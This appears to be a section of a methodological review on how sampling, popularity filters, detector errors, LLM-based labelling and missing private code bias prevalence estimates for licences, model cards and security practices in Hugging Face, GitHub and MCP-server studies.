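Pepe and colleagues found a licence tag on 32 per cent of all Hugging Face models in February 2023. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024), a study of activity on the site, reports 35 per cent. In April 2025 Jewitt and colleagues found declared licences on 605,367 of 1,627,519 models, or 37 per cent. But Chae and colleagues found them on 85 per cent of the 500 most-downloaded models.

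All four figures can be right. The 500 models are less than 0.02 per cent of the site, so every one of them could lose its licence without visibly changing the overall rate. The lower figures mostly reflect uploads that few people use. The 85 per cent figure reflects what a developer will probably find when choosing a famous model, but it is weak evidence about the thousands of moderately popular models in between.

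The rise from 32 to 37 per cent could come entirely from how each team treated vague labels. Jewitt and colleagues put 81,896 of the declared licences in an "unknown" category. Without those, their rate is also 32 per cent.

Combining different kinds of repository has a similar effect. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched all of Hugging Face for references to the EU's AI Act. In September 2026 the site had 3,030,698 models, of which 66.4 per cent had a card. The rate was 71.1 per cent for datasets and 99.5 per cent for hosted applications, which need a card to run. Pooling all three gives 76 per cent, which is higher than the rate for models or datasets and much lower than the rate for applications.

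Model cards were much rarer in October 2022, when 43 per cent of models had one. However, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues checked only whether the file existed, and training software now writes many cards automatically. The population had also changed almost completely, growing from about 75,000 models to 3 million. By Wu and colleagues' counts, 27 per cent of the models on the site in February 2026 were less than six months old. Comparisons between years therefore mostly compare different developers.

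### What stars and likes select

Popularity filters remove most models. Wu and colleagues had 967,002 models left after removing new and small ones, and requiring two likes reduced these to 66,909. Jewitt and colleagues required only one like in their study of licence texts and still lost 92 per cent of the models.

Even among popular projects, results can depend on how popular the sampled repositories are. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found an instruction file for coding agents in 26.3 per cent of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories, and in 59.6 per cent of the most-starred among them. A researcher who sampled only the most-starred would have reported more than twice the rate.

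Stars are a poorer guide to security. Kraishan found essentially no rank correlation between an MCP server's stars and the number of problems the scanner reported. But the scanner flagged a high-severity problem in 7.5 per cent of the most popular tenth of servers, against 11.1 per cent of all servers and 18.6 per cent of the second-least popular tenth. Popular servers also tend to have more code, which gives a scanner more chances to report problems, real or false. After adjusting for code size, age and other features, Kraishan found that the odds of a high-severity finding were roughly a fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for a server with none. A study of the most popular servers would therefore make the registry look safer than it is, but nobody could tell by how much from the stars alone.

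Likes and downloads also select different models. Jewitt and colleagues chose likes partly because earlier research had found them a strong proxy for adoption. Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between the two, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. (The true figure for the whole site may differ, because they had already removed models with fewer than two likes.)

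The choice between likes and downloads as a filter matters for research on derivative models. Compressed copies made up 14.7 per cent of the most-liked 10 per cent of models but 31.1 per cent of the least-liked 80 per cent. When models were ranked by downloads, this difference almost disappeared. People apparently download compressed copies but like the originals, so a filter based on likes removes many of the copies that people run.

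Some filters favour the practice being measured. *The AI Community Building the Future?* found more activity in repositories with a licence than in those without one, so nearly any activity filter will raise the licence rate. Jewitt and colleagues could trace licences from datasets onwards only for models with a training dataset named in their own records or an ancestor's, which reduced the number of models from 152,246 to 39,942. *Don't Trust the Label* faced the same problem and says the effect on its results is unclear. Developers who name their data seem more likely to be careful about licences too. If they are, real compliance rates are lower than the reported ones.

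### When to count models, downloads or applications

Researchers should count models to learn what developers do when they publish, since each upload is one decision, and weight models by downloads to learn what a typical user encounters. In 2022, only 43 per cent of models had a card, but those models received 90.5 per cent of downloads. On average, a model with a card had nearly 13 times as many downloads as one without.

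Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. Wu and colleagues note that these counts include automatic retrievals by software, so a test server that fetches a model every night can add more to the count than a company that downloads it once and serves a million customers. Longpre and colleagues reduced this problem by counting at most one download per user per day.

Weighting by downloads can also make practice look worse. Longpre and colleagues found that 31 per cent of downloads in 2025 went to models with no documented licence. Among the top 500 models, the share without one was about half that, at 15 per cent. The samples and definitions differ, but a few heavily downloaded models with no licence could produce such a gap on their own.

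Applications are the better unit for questions about what reaches the public, such as whether a program passes on a model's terms. One popular model without a licence text can affect hundreds of applications. But an application that nobody runs counts as much as one with a million users, and GitHub doesn't publish how many users each application has. Links between models and applications help researchers find where terms disappear.

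### Correcting for an imperfect detector

A detector makes two kinds of mistake: it misses real cases and it flags false ones. Its sensitivity is its recall, and its specificity is the share of repositories without the trait that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate combines the true cases it finds with the false ones it adds:

$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

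Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 repositories contain a working key, a true rate of 1 per cent. A scanner has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, which sounds good. It finds 80 of the 100 keys, but it also flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900 repositories, which is 198 false alarms. The observed rate is 278 in 10,000, or 2.78 per cent. Putting this into the formula gives

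$$\frac{0.0278 + 0.98 - 1}{0.80 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.0078}{0.78} = 0.01$$

and so recovers the true rate of 1 per cent.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the figures that go into it. If the team assumed a specificity of 99 per cent, it would get a rate of 2.3 per cent, and if it assumed 97 per cent, it would get a negative rate, which is impossible. For a trait that half of all repositories have, the same mistakes would change the result by less than one percentage point. Taking a scanner's accuracy from somebody else's evaluation, as Gu and colleagues did for secrets, is therefore risky when the trait is rare.

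Precision also rises as the trait becomes more common. Only 80 of the scanner's 278 hits are right, or 29 per cent. If one repository in ten had a key, 82 per cent of the same scanner's hits would be right. This is one reason a keyword search can work well in one place and fail in another. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) searched the contribution guidelines of the 1,000 most-starred active GitHub projects for rules on using AI. Of the 158 files that matched, 113 (72 per cent) had such rules, compared with the 6 per cent for a phrase search for prompt injections.

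Kraishan used a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the measured precision. For command injection, only 7 of 42 checked findings were correct, so the rate fell from 1.06 to 0.18 per cent. This removes the false alarms but doesn't add back cases the detector missed. In the example with 100 keys, it would give 0.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Missed cases are the hardest to measure. The scanner in the example leaves 9,722 repositories unflagged, and 20 of them contain a key. A researcher who reads 100 of the unflagged repositories has about an 81 per cent chance of finding none of the 20, and may conclude that the scanner misses nothing. A researcher who finds one would estimate 97 missed keys and a true rate of almost 1.8 per cent.

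Kraishan read 120 files that the scanner had not flagged and found real problems in two. Kraishan describes this miss rate, 1.7 per cent, as small and reports recall of at least 94 per cent within the labelled sample. That figure is much too high to apply to the whole registry, because the sample includes 294 flagged findings and only 120 unflagged files, while the scanner left about 244,000 files unflagged. If 1.7 per cent of those had problems, there would be about 4,000 such files, compared with the scanner's 4,719 findings, true and false. Across the plausible range for the miss rate, the number of missed files runs from about 1,200 to 14,000. Kraishan acknowledges that recall for the population is unknown and rightly treats the corrected rates as lower bounds.

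### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models to label files because the models can process text that pattern matching can't. In *A Methodological Framework for LLM-Based Mining of Software Repositories* (2025), De Martino, Castaño and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that did this and surveyed 22 researchers. They identified nine main threats to such studies and developed a six-stage procedure for addressing them.

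In the basic method, described in an earlier version of the procedure, researchers label a pilot sample by hand, have the model label the same sample, and then revise the prompt until the two sets of labels agree well enough. They then compare several models and check the final output for invented answers. The agreement they publish should be measured on new examples, because a prompt revised to fit one sample will usually do worse on the next.

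Raw agreement can be misleading for rare traits. Suppose that a person and a model each mark two of 100 model cards as describing a risk of fraud, but choose different cards. They agree on 96 of the 100 and have not agreed on a single case of fraud. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

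Here chance agreement is 96.08 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero. The two people who labelled every match in the AI Act study also agreed 96 per cent of the time, but their kappa was 0.93, close to the maximum of 1. For discussion threads it was 0.79. A high kappa shows two readers apply the categories in the same way, though they can still make the same mistakes.

Language models also make systematic errors, which a larger sample doesn't correct. If a model treats every mention of "safety" as a safety measure, it will repeat the mistake when it labels another 10,000 cards. De Martino and colleagues cite earlier work warning that a model may have seen the material in training and that a company can change a hosted model without notice. The first problem could affect famous projects most, because a model may draw its answers from its training data instead of the file.

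How best to divide labelling between people and models depends on how rare the trait is. In the study of hidden instructions, a model that wrongly flagged one harmless post in 10,000 would have produced about 14,000 false alarms, compared with 43 real attacks. The researchers used models to narrow the search and people to make the final decisions, which is slow but keeps false alarms out of the final count. For common traits, a model can label everything while people check a random sample and correct the total. Yan did this with security rules for Claude Code, and the estimate fell from 16.6 to 4.4 per cent. When no person checks a language model's labels, as in 10a Labs' classification of applications, the results are best treated as rough estimates.

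### The interval around 8 of 157

Dai and colleagues found tests for prompt injection or similar attacks in eight of 157 agent projects, or 5.1 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved such a figure. For rare traits, the Wilson interval, which Kraishan also uses, is more reliable than the usual textbook formula:

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

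Here *k* is the number of projects with such tests (8), *n* is the number of projects studied (157), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The result is about 2.6 to 9.7 per cent. (The textbook formula gives 1.7 to 8.5.)

The interval is calculated as if the 157 projects were a random sample of the population of interest, but Dai and colleagues kept only projects with at least 100 stars. If 5.1 per cent of popular agents had such tests but only 1 per cent of the rest did, and unpopular agents were ten times as numerous, the rate for all agents would be 1.4 per cent, well outside the interval. Adding more projects with at least 100 stars would narrow the interval without bringing it any closer to 1.4 per cent.

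The margin of error also doesn't account for labelling errors. If three of the eight projects test only how their prompts fit together, not how the model behaves, the count falls to five, or 3.2 per cent, even before allowing for sampling error.

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) studied the 4,023 most-downloaded of 555,755 models and reported a 2 per cent margin of error at 98 per cent confidence. A random sample of that size would justify the claim, but these models were chosen by number of downloads. A better design would divide projects into bands by popularity, sample randomly from each band and weight the results by band size. This would take little more work than studying the top band alone.

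### What public code leaves out

Private and commercial applications are the largest gap in the samples. Kraishan had no code for 7,290 of the 21,643 registered MCP servers, mostly because they had no usable link to a repository. The scanner reported high-severity problems in 11.1 per cent of the rest. The rate for the whole registry would be 7.4 per cent if none of the servers without code had such problems, and 41 per cent if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the public code can't narrow the range.

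The direction of the error probably differs by practice. Commercial applications often have paying customers who ask about security, so studies of public projects may understate how common logins, monitoring and security tests are. Private code may contain more secrets, though, because developers have less reason to keep a key out of code that they think no outsider will see. There is less reason to expect companies to handle licences better, because many of Google's and Meta's own releases lack the licence text.

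Public code looks less protected than it is when the model's provider or the hosting service supplies safeguards, because these don't appear in the code. An agent with no filter of its own may still use a model that resists most injections and run on a service that blocks dangerous connections. These safeguards don't change how many projects have tests, but they lower the risk to projects without tests. A developer who switched to a weaker model would lose some of that protection, but the safeguard counts would stay the same.

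Abandoned and toy projects make practice look worse than it is in software that people use. In the licence-text study, about 60 per cent of the applications that load a model had no stars. Excluding unstarred projects gives a fairer picture of working software, though it also removes useful tools that a small group relies on. Excluding them is a mistake when counting exposed secrets, because a key in a forgotten project may still work. In Kraishan's census, 2,548 servers pointed to repositories that no longer existed. If neglected projects are the most likely to disappear, the remaining ones make practice look slightly better than it is.

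Duplicates give extra weight to whatever people copy, which can raise or lower a rate and change a trend. By Rao and colleagues' count, the share of cards with real risk information fell by about five-sixths, from 13 per cent in 2022 to 2.1 per cent in 2024. Without duplicates, it fell by about two-fifths, from 1.0 to 0.6 per cent. The count with duplicates is better for judging how many cards warn their readers, and the count without them is better for judging how many developers wrote a warning themselves. Duplicates also make confidence intervals too narrow, since 100 copies of one card are closer to one observation than to 100.

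Both of Jewitt and colleagues' audits covered only Python applications. That was a reasonable choice because most code that loads models is in Python, but their counts of affected applications are certainly too low. The effect on the rates is harder to predict. Many web applications are written in JavaScript and send requests to a hosted model, so they raise fewer concerns about passing on a licence and more about exposed API keys.

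Human languages cause a similar problem. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues excluded records that were not in English, and an English keyword list would miss a risk section written in Chinese. Such searches will undercount the warnings in cards written in other languages.
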